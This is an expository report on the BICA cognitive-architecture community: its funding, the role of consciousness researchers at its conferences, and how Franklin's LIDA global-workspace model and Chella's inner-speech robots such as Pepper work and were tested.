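An organization that charges for each paper earns more when it accepts more. This is a reason to be cautious about how selective it is, but it does not show that money influenced the reviewers. The 83 percent figure is from 2011, while the known rule on fees is from 2025. Organizers may also accept most papers simply because they want a broad, informal meeting.

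### A society compared with an agency

DARPA paid its teams to work on their designs. A conference gives researchers an audience, a publication and a chance to find collaborators, but their salaries and equipment must come from elsewhere. The society could keep people interested in whole-mind architectures, but it could not pay for anything like Phase II.

George Mason's team had given DARPA no measurements of how well its architecture performed. In an experiment reported in the 2010 proceedings, a prototype controlled a virtual robot that had to learn its way around, and the robot did significantly better when the prototype's metacognition was switched on. The conference gave the team somewhere to present this result and a reason to finish the work, although one navigation task fell far short of the tests the team had proposed in 2006.

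An agency can also make its teams compete. A team that refused DARPA's Phase II tests would presumably have lost its funding. The society has no such power over its authors. The table that Lebiere's panel drew up could show, for example, that two architectures both had an episodic memory, but not whose memory worked better.

In return, the society is much harder to stop than DARPA's program was, because it does not depend on one sponsor's decision. If one researcher loses a grant, the others can still meet at the conference. The society can continue for as long as enough authors pay to attend, whether or not anyone is getting closer to a human-level machine, so its survival is poor evidence of technical progress.

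DARPA chose the program's teams and set their tasks, while the society's 2026 call is open to any topic in AI, cognitive modeling, brain science and related areas. The suggested topics include the Cognitive Decathlon and international trends in the funding of BICA research.

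## What money and visibility did consciousness researchers get from BICA?

One of four views at the 2009 symposium was that BICA research was for machine consciousness. Paper titles are a better guide to how much of each meeting was about the subject.

### Consciousness in the titles

The table counts titles that contain "conscious", "self-aware", "qualia" or "sentien", which matches both "sentient" and "sentience".

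| Year | Matching titles | All titles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0 | 50 | 0% |
| 2009 | 3 | 49 | 6% |
| 2010 | 0 | 35 | 0% |
| 2012 | 5 | 66 | 8% |
| 2019 | 2 | 79 | 3% |

Ten of the 279 titles match, or less than 4 percent, and none contains "qualia". The 2010 total includes the society's manifesto and a review of architectures, as well as the 33 papers that dblp lists. The 2012 total comes from the publisher because dblp's *BICA 2012* omits one paper that is in the printed book. The 2012 matches exclude a paper on the "unconscious guidance" of pedestrians, which is unrelated to conscious machines.

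No title in dblp's list for 2008 refers to consciousness. For 2009, the organizers listed "Physical support of conscious experience" as a topic in their call, which Conscious Robots posted. Three of dblp's titles for that year refer to consciousness. Raúl Arrabales and two colleagues wrote about assessing attempts at machine consciousness, Baars asked whether consciousness is "computationally functional", and Chella and two colleagues worked on a method for designing conscious robots.

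Invited papers account for much of the 2012 figure. The book has 15, and three match: Igor Aleksander and Helen Morton's on machine consciousness, Pentti Haikonen's on sentient robots, and Ricardo Sanz and Carlos Hernández's on self-aware systems. According to Chella and colleagues, the program committee accepted another 51 papers and abstracts from 80 submissions. Only two of those 51 match. Chella chaired the conference, so the high share may reflect whom he and the other organizers wanted to hear, more than what most BICA authors were working on.

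The two matches in dblp's *10th BICA 2019* came from different authors. Artem Sukhobokov and two colleagues proposed using consciousness and subconsciousness to integrate general and narrow AI. Evgenii Vityaev described consciousness as the brain's reflection of causal relationships in the outside world. By then, emotion was the more common subject, with six 2019 titles containing the word "emotion" or a form of it, compared with three in 2012.

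With numbers this small, one or two papers can double a year's share, so the table can't establish a trend. It also stops at 2019, so it would miss any later growth in interest in consciousness. It leaves out the proceedings for 2020, 2022 and 2023, the 460-page *Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures 2024* (Samsonovich and Liu, 2024), and *Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures 2025* (Samsonovich, Ramos and Liu, 2026), whose first volume has 532 pages.

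### What a title count misses

The 2010 volume shows that a count of zero can be misleading. Riccardo Manzotti's title mentions an "externalist and fringe inspired" architecture, but his abstract begins with consciousness, which he describes as both a capacity to feel and a way of accessing information. Haikonen's title mentions only "an experimental cognitive robot". The robot had sensors for shock and pleasure, which he called senses of "pain" and "pleasure", and it talked aloud to itself about what he called its "mental perception" of the situation.

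The editors of *Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures 2010* were more open about consciousness than most of their contributors. Their preface lists it, with robustness, flexibility and scalability, among the qualities of brains "that we want to achieve in artificial intelligence". A catalog record hosted by the University of Palermo, where Chella worked, gives the book two subject keywords, "Machine Consciousness" and "Cognitive Architecture". A catalog search for machine consciousness would therefore have found the book, although none of its paper titles uses the term.

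The 2012 book includes five papers with titles about consciousness, but its editors did not mention the subject in the preface. They divided the community's interests into two areas, the creation of intelligent artifacts and the computational modeling of the human brain.

Sometimes an abstract mentions consciousness only at the end. One paper in the 2016 conference program on EasyChair, whose title gives no hint of the subject, is about "pattern turnover" in artificial neural networks. If a trained network's connections are disturbed to the right degree, it produces new patterns of activity, some of which could serve as ideas or plans. The abstract proposes using the rhythm of these patterns to decide which parts of a large system deserve attention. It then compares the disturbance to the release of neurotransmitters in the brain, and claims that "a more complete theory of cognition, creativity,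 and consciousness emerges".

At least eight of the 49 papers in 2009, or 16 percent, had an author who worked on machine consciousness, compared with 6 percent when counted by title. Aleksander and David Gamez wrote two, Chella wrote two with different coauthors, and Arrabales, Baars, Franklin and Owen Holland, who had worked on the CRONOS robot, had one each. The author count includes papers that may have had little to do with consciousness, such as Chella's second paper, which was about interaction between people and robots.

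Two groups of authors changed their wording between 2009 and 2012. Arrabales, Agapito Ledezma and Araceli Sanchis assessed and characterized "machine consciousness implementations" in 2009 and "human-like behavior in cognitive architectures" in 2012. Chella, Massimo Cossentino and Valeria Seidita wrote about designing "artificial conscious robotic systems" in 2009 and about engineering "biologically inspired cognitive architectures" in 2012. It is unclear from the titles whether the work itself had changed. Because of the new wording, the count includes only the first paper of each pair.

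The count may also be too high, since two of the ten titles match only because they contain "self-aware", which in BICA usage doesn't necessarily imply any experience. One is Sanz and Hernández's paper, and the other is by Toshiyuki Takiguchi and Junichi Takeno, whose robot was meant to tell itself apart from others.

### The researchers and their roles

The next table lists eight researchers' main subjects in the same five volumes and the posts they held in the BICA community.

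| Researcher | Subjects presented | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Alexei Samsonovich, George Mason and later MEPhI | A learning partner for students (2008), metacognition (2009, 2010), extending architectures (2012), an emotionally intelligent assistant (2019) | Founding president of the society, symposium chair, editor of most volumes |
| Antonio Chella, Palermo | Robot guide and learning by imitation (2008), conscious robots (2009), emotional robots (2010, 2012) | Coeditor in 2010 and 2012, conference chair in 2012 |
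| Stan Franklin, Memphis | How a cognitive model produces and represents time (2009) | Organizing committee, 2012 |
| Igor Aleksander, Imperial College | Meaning in neural networks and the "mental stance" (2009), machine consciousness (2012) | Organizing committee, 2012 |
| David Gamez, Imperial College | The two 2009 papers with Aleksander | Program committee, 2012 |
| Ben Goertzel | A humanoid robot architecture (2008), a version of OpenCog (2009) | Coeditor in 2010 |
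| Raúl Arrabales, Carlos III University of Madrid | Assessing machine consciousness (2009), assessing humanlike behavior (2012) | Organizing committee, 2012 |
| James Reggia, Maryland | Short-term memory (2009) | Program committee, 2012 |

Samsonovich and Reggia are the only participants in DARPA's program known to have attended the meetings. Samsonovich had published on the conscious self before the program began, but his BICA papers were mostly about other subjects. In 2010, for example, he and Ascoli presented NeuroNavigator, a network of simulated neurons modeled on the hippocampus. An agent using it explored a virtual environment and then had to reach an object it had already seen. At each step it "imagined" the moves it had made from that place before and chose one.

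Reggia, by contrast, published on consciousness after his work for DARPA. His team's DARPA design did not depend on a theory of consciousness, and his 2009 paper described a short-term memory based on oscillations. DARPA therefore did not fund him as a consciousness researcher, but it did pay for some of his earlier brain modeling.

Aleksander, Gamez and Arrabales came from machine consciousness, and BICA let them present the subject to researchers who worked on robots, brain models and AI. One of Aleksander and Gamez's 2009 papers evaluated meaning in neural networks with "effective information", a measure the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi had used in his theory of consciousness. Aleksander's paper comes first in the 2012 book only because the editors put the invited papers in alphabetical order.

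Franklin and Chella would have had a place at BICA even without writing about consciousness, since Franklin worked on a cognitive architecture and Chella worked on robots. Chella's 2010 paper described a small humanoid robot whose behavior depended on its emotional state and "personality". The robot's software placed what it perceived in a space of emotional states, using a statistical method for finding similarities of meaning between texts. In 2012 he coauthored five papers, none of which mentions consciousness in its title.

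Goertzel came to BICA through artificial general intelligence, the effort to build machines that can do any intellectual task. In 2008 he and Hugo de Garis presented a design for humanoid robots, and in 2009 he and Deborah Duong presented one that combined neural networks with symbolic AI. The table includes him mainly because he coedited a volume whose preface looked forward to conscious agents.

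The consciousness researchers were more prominent on committees than in the titles. Of the 19 people on the 2012 organizing committee, eight had worked on conscious or self-aware machines: Aleksander, Arrabales, Franklin, Haikonen, Holland, Manzotti, Sanz and Takeno. There were nine if Samsonovich is counted. In their preface, Chella and colleagues named 14 "top-level scientists" at the meeting. They included Aleksander, Arrabales, Haikonen and Sanz, as well as the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro, known for his lifelike androids, and Karlheinz Meier, who was building electronic models of the brain.

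According to The Kurzweil Library, Holland had also been a keynote speaker at the society's first meeting in 2010, along with Grossberg and Alexandr Letichevsky, a Ukrainian computer scientist. A researcher on conscious robots thus had one of the most visible places on the program, although no title that year contained the word.

By 2019, the group that had been so visible in Palermo no longer seemed to make up a large part of the community's published work. Of the eight people in the table, only Samsonovich had a paper in that year's volume. Consciousness researchers still appeared with leading architecture researchers, however. Takeno and Piotr Boltuc, a philosopher who had written on machine consciousness, were invited speakers in 2023, and _Abstracts of invited talks given at BICA*AI 2023_ (Boltuc, Fahlman and colleagues, 2024) also included Laird and Ron Sun.

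### Three kinds of money

Two of the eight teams DARPA funded in Phase I had a member in the table above. If both received an average share of the $9.5 million, they got about $2.4 million between them, but the actual amounts may have been quite different. The Maryland team spent its share on models of language, memory and movement. Only the George Mason award paid for a design built around a self, and that team promised DARPA self-awareness only in the functional sense. No known Phase I project had phenomenal consciousness as its stated goal.

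Neurology Reviews did not list Memphis, Palermo or Imperial College among the Phase I institutions. Its list was incomplete, so the omission isn't conclusive. But all fifteen institutions it named were American, which makes awards to Palermo and Imperial less likely, and Franklin and Chella had other sponsors.

The US Navy paid for Franklin's group to develop IDA, a program for assigning sailors to new jobs, and LIDA grew out of it. Work on IDA began before DARPA issued the BICA call. The US Air Force paid for some of Chella's later robot work, more than a decade after DARPA had cancelled BICA. It is less clear who paid for Aleksander and Gamez's BICA papers, but nothing connects either researcher with DARPA's program.

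The American military therefore paid for research by people interested in conscious machines, through more than one agency. DARPA's program cannot have started this, because the Navy was already funding such researchers before BICA existed. The two sponsors also had practical reasons to pay. A program that finds suitable jobs for sailors is useful whether or not it is conscious, and so is a robot that works well with people.

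*The society's money.* There is no sign that the BICA Society has ever paid anyone for research. In 2012 the support went the other way. The society chose Palermo for its first European conference in recognition of the help it had received from the university's robotics laboratory. The call for papers that Williams (2012), in *CFP BICA 2012*, sent to a mailing list named the society and the University of Palermo as sponsors. The society may therefore have covered some of the cost of the meeting, but Chella and colleagues also thanked several other organizations:

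- Humanobs, a research project funded by the European Union;
- ICAR, an institute of Italy's National Research Council;
- a center for knowledge technologies and a company called Informamuse;
- the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence;
- the city, provincial and regional governments.

The European Union's money went first to Humanobs, and some of it then helped to pay for a BICA conference. The conference was funded partly from other people's grants and had none to offer. Authors also paid fees to take part, at least in 2025. For most consciousness researchers, then, taking part in BICA was probably an expense that a university or an existing grant had to cover.

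BICA could still have helped consciousness researchers indirectly. Grant applicants can list invited papers, committee posts and edited volumes as evidence of standing in their field, and the Palermo meeting supplied many of these. The program committee also put its members in contact with possible sponsors and partners, since it included people from the Air Force Research Laboratory, the Naval Research Laboratory, IBM, Lockheed Martin and Raytheon. A small workshop devoted only to machine consciousness would probably have had more trouble attracting them. There is no evidence that anyone Chella met through BICA helped him get his Air Force support, which is the strongest candidate for such a benefit.

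### A consciousness journal publishes BICA papers

In 2010 the International Journal of Machine Consciousness published a special issue (volume 2, number 2) on biologically inspired cognitive architectures. Samsonovich guest-edited the issue, which contained selected papers from the 2008, 2009 and 2010 meetings. The preface to the society's first proceedings refers readers to it.

One of the articles was Mueller's *A Partial Implementation of the BICA Cognitive Decathlon*. In his blog post *The Cognitive Decathlon*, Mueller (2010) called the cancellation of DARPA's program sad and perhaps inevitable. By then he had made many of the tests available in the Psychology Experiment Building Language (PEBL), software for running psychological experiments.

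Mueller concentrated on tasks that people and standard AI programs tend to do differently, which fit his earlier interest in whether machines make humanlike errors. A researcher could give the PEBL tests to people straight away, but a machine would still have needed a way to read the screen and respond.

Six years after Mueller's article, it was evidently still difficult to enter different architectures in the same set of tests. At the 2016 conference, one group pointed out that programmers often don't translate a task's display into a form that software can read. Even when they do, each task may need its own connection, and the human and machine versions may differ in content. The group proposed a standard interface for all such tasks and named cognitive decathlons among the contests it would help.

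The abstract of Mueller's article presents the decathlon as a modern version of the Turing test and does not mention consciousness. The article was an odd choice for a journal of machine consciousness, unless the aim was to publish the best of BICA whatever its subject. The arrangement made sense for both sides:

- *For the BICA community*, the journal offered publication at a time when the community had no journal of its own. The 2008 and 2009 papers had come out only as AAAI technical reports, and universities often give more credit for a journal article.
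- *For the journal*, which was only in its second volume, BICA offered a supply of papers. It also offered authors such as Mueller, who might not otherwise have submitted anything to a publication with "consciousness" in its name.

Personal connections probably helped. Chella edited the journal and coedited the society's proceedings with Samsonovich that year. The two could therefore arrange most of the exchange themselves, without wider agreement among BICA's authors that consciousness was central to their work.

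The timing also suggests an informal arrangement. Mueller announced on October 24, 2010, that his article had just come out, and the first BICA Society meeting opened on November 13. Any papers in the issue from the 2010 meeting must have been chosen before they were presented.

The connection continued after the community got its own journal. Conscious Robots' *BICA 2012* carried a call with a promise to publish extended versions of selected papers in both Elsevier's new *Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures* and the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*. Authors could therefore choose a journal according to whether they wanted to write openly about consciousness or avoid the word.

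A consciousness journal published a test that DARPA had paid for. In this case BICA research used an outlet from the consciousness field, so it is too simple to describe BICA only as a respectable cover for consciousness researchers. Mueller announced the publication on his blog without apology or explanation, so he at least does not seem to have thought the journal's name would embarrass him.

### Attention from outside

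Citations are one way to measure whether people outside the community noticed this work. In about May 2024, the publisher's page for Mueller's article listed 16 citations in Crossref, a database of scholarly publications, or little more than one a year. The true number may be higher because Crossref counts only the references that publishers supply, and the total does not separate citations by BICA authors from those by outsiders.

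The figure is also a poor measure of interest in consciousness. The article was a practical guide to a set of tests, and a psychologist could cite it for the software without caring about DARPA, BICA or conscious machines. Judging the reach of the consciousness papers would require separate citation counts for them, excluding self-citations and citations by other BICA regulars.

The press coverage is similarly indirect. Mueller reported that Danger Room, Wired's military technology blog, had featured his work. This brought the decathlon to a much larger audience than a specialist journal could reach, but the decathlon's link with the Pentagon was probably a large part of the appeal. The Kurzweil Library publicized the first BICA Society meeting to readers who already followed predictions about humanlike machines. Its announcement named Holland as a speaker and described the goal as a computational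 equivalent of the human mind. Neither example shows that neuroscientists or philosophers who studied consciousness read BICA papers.

The best-documented benefit was contact with other researchers at the meetings. In Palermo, people who wanted to build conscious machines could present their work to brain modelers, roboticists and engineers from more than 20 countries, and several of those presenting this work helped organize the meeting's program. It is harder to tell how many of their listeners took the idea of a conscious machine seriously, because most of the papers were on other subjects.

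## How does a theory of consciousness run as a cognitive architecture?

Franklin and Chella both brought working systems to the BICA community. Franklin's group at the University of Memphis built LIDA, an architecture that implements global workspace theory as a sequence of program steps. Chella's group in Palermo built robots that talk to themselves and use what they hear. Both groups can identify the part of their system that they connect with consciousness, so it is possible to ask what the system would do without it.

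### Global workspace theory

Baars published his theory of competition and broadcast in 1988. It assumes that the brain contains a very large number of specialized, unconscious processes that run in parallel. One might recognize faces while another keeps the body upright. Each has little access to the others' results. Baars and Franklin (2003) associate consciousness with a fleeting memory capacity, the global workspace. It holds very little, so the processes compete, and sometimes cooperate, to put something in it.

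*The Timing of the Cognitive Cycle* (Madl, Baars and Franklin, 2011) repeats Baars's comparison of the mind to a theater. Attention is a spotlight that lights one spot on the stage, and only what is in that spot is conscious. The specialized processes are the audience, sitting in the dark. The main function of consciousness is to get the same information to all of them.

According to *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024), Baars thought that a content stays in the workspace only if the processes that receive it send activation back. Through the broadcast, a conscious goal also recruits unconscious processes that can carry it out, unless a conflicting goal is conscious too.

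To implement this outline, a programmer must also specify how strong each competing content is, when the competition takes place and which processes receive the result. LIDA supplies these details. *Global Workspace Theory, its LIDA Model and the Underlying Neuroscience* (Franklin, Strain and colleagues, 2012) presented the theory and the architecture together in the first volume of the BICA journal. The same journal published the fullest description, *A LIDA Cognitive Model Tutorial* (Franklin, Madl and colleagues, 2016), which describes LIDA as a "specification and fleshing out" of Baars's theory.

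### One cycle of LIDA

LIDA repeats a cognitive cycle, which the group regards as the atom of thinking. In each cycle an agent takes in its situation, settles on the part that matters most and chooses something to do. The steps are as follows:

1. *Perception.* Feature detectors examine the incoming data and pass activation to nodes in a recognition memory. A node stands for something the agent knows, such as an object, a feeling or a category. If its activation exceeds a threshold, the program copies it into the Workspace.
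2. *Understanding.* The Workspace holds the agent's picture of its current situation. Whatever enters it brings up related memories. Codelets, which are small programs that each watch for one kind of condition, add further connections, for example that one event caused another.
3. *Forming coalitions.* Attention codelets search the Workspace for content that matches their concerns. One may look for sudden movement, another for anything that helps with the current goal. A codelet that finds something packages it as a "coalition" and sends it to the Global Workspace.
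4. *Competition.* The coalition with the highest activation wins. The competition starts when one coalition exceeds a threshold, when all of them together exceed another, when no new coalition has arrived for a while, or when too much time has passed since the last broadcast.
5. *Broadcast.* The program sends the winner's content to almost every module.
6. *Learning.* Each memory takes what suits it from the broadcast, strengthening old entries and creating new ones. Most new entries decay unless later broadcasts reinforce them.
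7. *Choosing an action.* Procedural memory contains "schemes", each with a context, an action and an expected result. Schemes that match the broadcast send copies of themselves to a module that selects one. The program then creates an expectation codelet to watch for the result.

LIDA has two workspaces with confusingly similar names. The Workspace in steps 1 to 3 is large, and its contents are "preconscious": any of them could become conscious, but none is yet. The coalitions compete in the Global Workspace. Only the broadcast and action selection have to happen one at a time. Everything else runs in parallel, and a new cycle can begin before the last one has finished.

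### A worked example

Suppose a kitchen robot runs LIDA. Milk is rising in a pan, the doorbell has just rung, and the recipe calls for flour next. Three attention codelets have each formed a coalition.

Four factors determine a coalition's activation: the activation of its content, the codelet's base level (which rises when its coalitions win), how well the content matches the codelet's concern, and how far the attention codelets have recovered from the last strong winner. The numbers below and the rule of multiplying them are invented.

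| Coalition | Content | Base level | Match | Recovery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk rising | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Doorbell | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Flour needed | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.38 |

If the threshold for a single coalition is 0.60, the milk coalition starts the competition and wins it. The program broadcasts "milk rising, burner on high". Episodic memory stores the event, recognition memory strengthens its nodes for rising milk, and the codelet that found the milk gains base-level activation. Two schemes in procedural memory match the broadcast. Turning the burner down gets an activation of 0.7 and lifting the pan gets 0.5, so the robot turns the burner down. An expectation codelet then checks whether the milk settles.

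The robot has registered the doorbell but does nothing about it, and episodic memory keeps no record of the ring. The ring can stay in the Workspace for some tens of seconds and compete again, but a very strong winner leaves the attention codelets weaker for a while. If the recovery factor falls to 0.4, the ring scores only 0.20 the next time it competes. It would then probably win only when competition is weak, and it might decay before that happens.

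### Slower decisions and faster reactions

Reaching for a glass of water needs only one cycle, but a deliberate decision takes many. For deliberate decisions, LIDA's designers adapted an idea from the psychologist William James. An option, such as having a beer, becomes conscious and starts a timer. If no objection becomes conscious before the timer runs out, the option becomes a goal. An objection ("it's too early") stops the timer, a supporting thought restarts it, and a rival option starts its own timer.

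LIDA's design also includes two ways of acting without a broadcast. A driver may brake for a swerving car before becoming conscious of it. Franklin and colleagues call such a learned shortcut an "alarm". In a practiced sequence such as walking, each step can trigger the next directly.

In 2016, the LIDA tutorial's table of modules listed the Global Workspace, procedural memory and action selection as fully implemented, perception and learning as partly implemented, and emotions, alarms and deliberate decisions as not implemented. Several years later, *Cognitive modeling, ecological psychology, and musical improvisation* still described LIDA as "partially computational".

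### How long a cycle takes

Madl and colleagues estimated the length of each phase in people from other researchers' experiments:

| Phase | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Perception | 80–100 milliseconds |
| Start of the broadcast | 200–280 milliseconds after the stimulus |
| Selection of an action | a further 60–110 milliseconds |
| Whole cycle | 260–390 milliseconds |

For perception, Madl and colleagues relied partly on experiments in which magnetic pulses disturbed the visual system. The pulses were most disruptive 80 to 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared and had almost no effect after that. For the broadcast, they used studies that compared brain activity when people did and did not consciously see the same stimulus. In one study that used briefly shown words, conscious processing appeared at 200 to 300 milliseconds. They estimated the time for action selection by subtracting one time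 from another in several experiments, and set aside a result of 20 milliseconds as an outlier.

They call the figures working estimates, taken from very simple tasks that mostly did not involve memory. The group later gave a wider range of 200 to 500 milliseconds for a cycle in people, in *Embodied Intelligence* (Kronsted, Kugele and colleagues, 2022).

The estimates agree well with experiments in which people take 356 to 400 milliseconds to choose between two responses. The simplest reaction tasks are harder to explain. Young adults need about 190 to 220 milliseconds to respond to a single signal, including about 20 for the command to travel from the brain to the hand. They have therefore settled on the response after 170 to 200 milliseconds, when the broadcast has at best just begun.

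Madl and colleagues point out that people prepare the movement before the signal comes, which shortens action selection. But even if preparation eliminated that phase, a broadcast that starts at 200 milliseconds would come too late for most of these responses. Either the broadcast starts earlier when people know what to expect, or they press the button without waiting for it. LIDA's design allows for responding without waiting for the broadcast, but the software did not.

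### What LIDA agents reproduced

The first agent built to test these timings pressed a button when a light turned green. It took an average of 283 milliseconds over 30 trials, compared with about 200 for people. Madl and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the agent's inability to anticipate the signal.

This was a weak test. The group had used human data to set the attention codelets to run every 200 milliseconds and action selection to run every 110, so the agent could hardly have been much faster or slower. The agent also had only one coalition at a time and one applicable action in any situation, so it had no competition to resolve.

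The second agent addressed whether consciousness comes in separate moments, like the frames of a film. In 1968 the psychologist D. A. Allport had shown people a horizontal line that repeatedly jumped upward through 12 positions. They adjusted its speed until they saw no movement, only 12 lines flickering together. In one version the line swept the full screen, and in the other it swept half the screen, after which the display stayed blank for an equal time.

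If consciousness consisted of separate frames with nothing carried over, the half-screen movement should disappear at two different cycle times, one twice as long as the other. A frame could take in a whole cycle, or frames with all the lines could alternate with empty ones. People who started slowly and sped the line up would then stop at the longer time, and people who started fast and slowed it down would stop at the shorter one. The average cycle times, in milliseconds, were these:

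| Version | People | LIDA agent |
|---|---|---|
| Half screen, speeding up | 95.5 | 96 |
| Half screen, slowing down | 81.4 | 96 |
| Full screen, speeding up | 86.2 | 84 |
| Full screen, slowing down | 70.7 | 84 |

Allport's subjects showed a difference much smaller than one half, which counted against separate frames. LIDA has separate frames, one per broadcast, but important contents can persist from one frame into the next. With this persistence, the agent also avoided the large difference. Its result was within about 2 milliseconds of the human average when the line sped up, but 13 to 15 milliseconds too high when the line slowed down, because the agent showed no difference between the two directions. Madl and colleagues regard the human difference between directions as not significant. Their result shows that Allport's data are compatible with a mechanism that has separate broadcasts,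 but not that people have one.

A third agent simulated the attentional blink. People watching a rapid stream of digits can usually report two letters that appear in it if the letters are next to each other or at least half a second apart. If one digit comes between them, people almost always miss the second letter. In *A LIDA-based Model of the Attentional Blink*, Madl and Franklin (2012) gave an explanation that they called preliminary. They assumed a limited attentional resource that takes about 400 milliseconds to recharge, the recovery factor in the kitchen example. With this assumption, the agent reproduced human performance accurately, according to the tutorial. A system in the brain recovers on a similar timescale, which gives the assumption some support, but a recharge time of that length already comes close to describing the effect.

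The fourth experiment concerned learning what to attend to. One of two white rectangles changed color for 200 milliseconds, and a black target then appeared in either rectangle. The agent responded in 360 milliseconds on average when the target appeared in the rectangle that had changed color and in 380 when it appeared in the other. Franklin and colleagues report that people performed similarly.

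Madl and colleagues acknowledge how much fitting was involved and write that consistent results do not prove the cycle or its timings correct. They think a better test would be for agents to reproduce many different experiments with one fixed set of parameters. Each agent in the tutorial simulated one experiment, so LIDA had not yet passed that test.

### LIDA without the broadcast

LIDA's designers write that a content "becomes conscious in the functional sense" when the program broadcasts it. If a programmer removed the broadcast, the kitchen robot would still detect the milk and form a coalition about it, but its procedural memory would never receive that content, so the robot would let the milk boil over. It would also stop learning, because new memories come from broadcasts. Only alarms and practiced sequences could still produce action, but the 2016 software had neither.

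The claim that learning depends on the broadcast also applies to people. Franklin and colleagues hold that consciousness is necessary and sufficient for significant learning in unimpaired humans. They dismiss reported cases of subliminal learning as priming, which they consider too limited and brief to count. Good evidence of lasting learning without awareness would therefore weigh against LIDA.

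Removing the broadcast would matter much less in a simple agent if the programmer replaced it with something else. In the reaction-time agent, a direct connection from the light detector to the button could produce the same presses. A broadcast is useful when several contents compete and many modules could use the winner, but LIDA's published simulations mostly involved small tasks with few modules.

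The group writes in a footnote to the tutorial that the "LIDA model makes no claims regarding phenomenal consciousness." Madl and colleagues include a similar note, although their Allport agent models what they call "phenomenal simultaneity". In people, this means that the lines seem to be there at the same time, but in the agent it can only mean that one broadcast contains them all.

The group had earlier been less reserved in presenting its work. In *LIDA*, Franklin, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2007) introduced the architecture as a working model of "machine consciousness" and a theoretical foundation for it. *Papers*, the list kept by Franklin's Cognitive Computing Research Group (CCRG), includes a 2008 article called "A Phenomenally Conscious Robot?" and a 2009 one on architectures to support both kinds of consciousness. The researchers were plainly interested in experience, but the architecture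 does not depend on any answer to questions about it.

LIDA also had little self-awareness in the BICA sense. The group planned to build metacognition out of deliberate decisions, which it had not implemented. The George Mason architecture, by contrast, had a detailed model of the self but no theory of how contents become conscious.

### The workspace in language-model agents

As of March 2026, the most recent papers on the Memphis group's list were from 2023. The last entries include two by Daqi Dong on agents that describe their own conscious contents. Other researchers have meanwhile applied the theory to agents that use a large language model to make plans and operate other software.

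*Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) lists several of these systems. CogniPair (2025) uses a version of the theory to simulate speed dating and hiring. The Unified Mind Model (2025) bases the overall design of an autonomous agent on the workspace. *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs* (2026) criticizes the usual arrangement, in which several agents share a memory that passively stores what they put there. It proposes actively broadcasting information to all the agents instead.

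*Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing* takes only one idea from this tradition. Processes that monitor the health of an agent's software tools run in parallel, compete, and broadcast the winning signal. The paper traces this pattern to Baars and LIDA but presents it as engineering, not as a model of the mind. The design includes the step that Franklin's group calls functionally conscious, but nobody involved describes the tool monitor as conscious.

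Training may also have produced something like a workspace in a language model without anyone designing it. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) proposes a causal protocol for verifying whether a model really computes with such a workspace. The question is easier to answer for LIDA, because its programmers built the workspace and can switch it off.

### Chella's robots

Chella has worked with the same theory. *From Smart Sensing to Consciousness* (2022) describes a model by Huang, Chella and Cangelosi in which attention controls access to a global workspace divided into separate nodes. They assumed that a system could be conscious without every specialized module of human cognition. Chella's best-known robots, however, rely on loops that feed their own output back to them.

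In the earlier loop, the robot used an internal model of its surroundings to predict what its camera should show, then compared the prediction with the image. If the model predicted a display case on the left but the camera showed a person there, the program used the mismatch to determine where to look again and which part of the model to correct. LIDA's expectation codelets make a similar comparison, but only for the results of the agent's own actions.

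The later loop consists of words. Chella, Pipitone and colleagues (2020), in *Developing Self-Awareness in Robots via Inner Speech*, started from psychological research on how people use silent speech to regulate themselves and refocus their attention. They based their architecture on the Standard Model of Mind, Laird and others' outline of the parts that many cognitive architectures share, and ran it on Pepper, a small humanoid robot.

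An invented example shows how the loop works. Pepper's camera and a shape classifier identify an apple, and the label "apple" enters working memory. The label calls up a fact from long-term memory, and a rule turns that fact into a sentence, "An apple is a fruit." The robot says this aloud and then processes it as if someone else had spoken, so "fruit" enters working memory as new input. That calls up another fact, "Fruit goes in the bowl," which gives the robot an action to take.

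Feeding speech back in was not a new idea. *Automation Inner Speech as an Anthropomorphic Feature Affecting Human Trust* credits Luc Steels with the argument that an agent can find and repair errors in its language by processing its own output as input. Clowes thought the loop could also direct attention and support other abilities. He and Morse compared groups of simulated agents with and without such a loop on the same tasks.

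### The mirror test and the dinner table

Earlier robots mostly took the mirror test by matching the movements they saw with their own. The robot in *Robot passes the mirror test by inner speech* (Pipitone and Chella, 2021) reasons in words instead. The program translates the robot's signals into symbols, and the robot talks to itself about them to infer whether the reflection is its own.

Pepper passed the mirror test, which shows that inner speech is one way to recognize oneself in a mirror. Robots had already done this by matching movements, so the result does not show that inner speech is necessary. A person who passes is also usually thought to have acquired the concept of a self along the way, whereas Pepper's programmers supplied the symbols it reasoned with.

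In *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Human Trust and Anthropomorphism*, Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues (2023) studied the people who listen to such a robot. Participants set a table with Pepper, either moving the objects themselves or asking the robot to do it. Pepper gave both groups short, formal, factual feedback. In the experimental group, it sometimes added inner speech, in the form of friendly, informal personal comments. The researchers tested participants before and after because they expected inner speech to increase trust and make the robot seem more humanlike, alive, likeable, intelligent and safe.

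Pipitone and colleagues fixed the structure of both kinds of speech in advance so that everyone in a group would have the same experience. That makes the groups easier to compare but limits what the comparison can reveal about the architecture. The experimental group heard a robot that talked more, expressed values and sounded friendlier. A robot playing recorded sentences could have had the same effect. To find out whether the loop helps the robot think, researchers would have to compare the robot's performance with and without it, as Clowes and Morse did with their simulated agents.

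### Pepper without inner speech

Chella's group holds that hearing its own words is the step that gives the robot self-awareness. *What robots want?*, which Pipitone and Chella also published in 2021, follows the psychologist Alain Morin in closely linking inner speech to consciousness and self-consciousness. Chella made a stronger claim to the Italian news agency ANSA (2021), saying, "We'd like to show that robots are machines able to think." He also called it stunning that a robot could have "a sort of thought", but in neither remark did he claim that Pepper feels anything.

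If a programmer cut the connection between Pepper's speech and its hearing, the robot could still identify the apple and say that it is a fruit. But it would not put the apple in the bowl, because it needed to hear the first fact to reach the second. The programmer could fix this by writing the word "fruit" directly into working memory. Pepper would then put the apple in the bowl silently, and a person nearby would no longer hear why.

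## Did calling the work cognitive architecture change the claims about consciousness?

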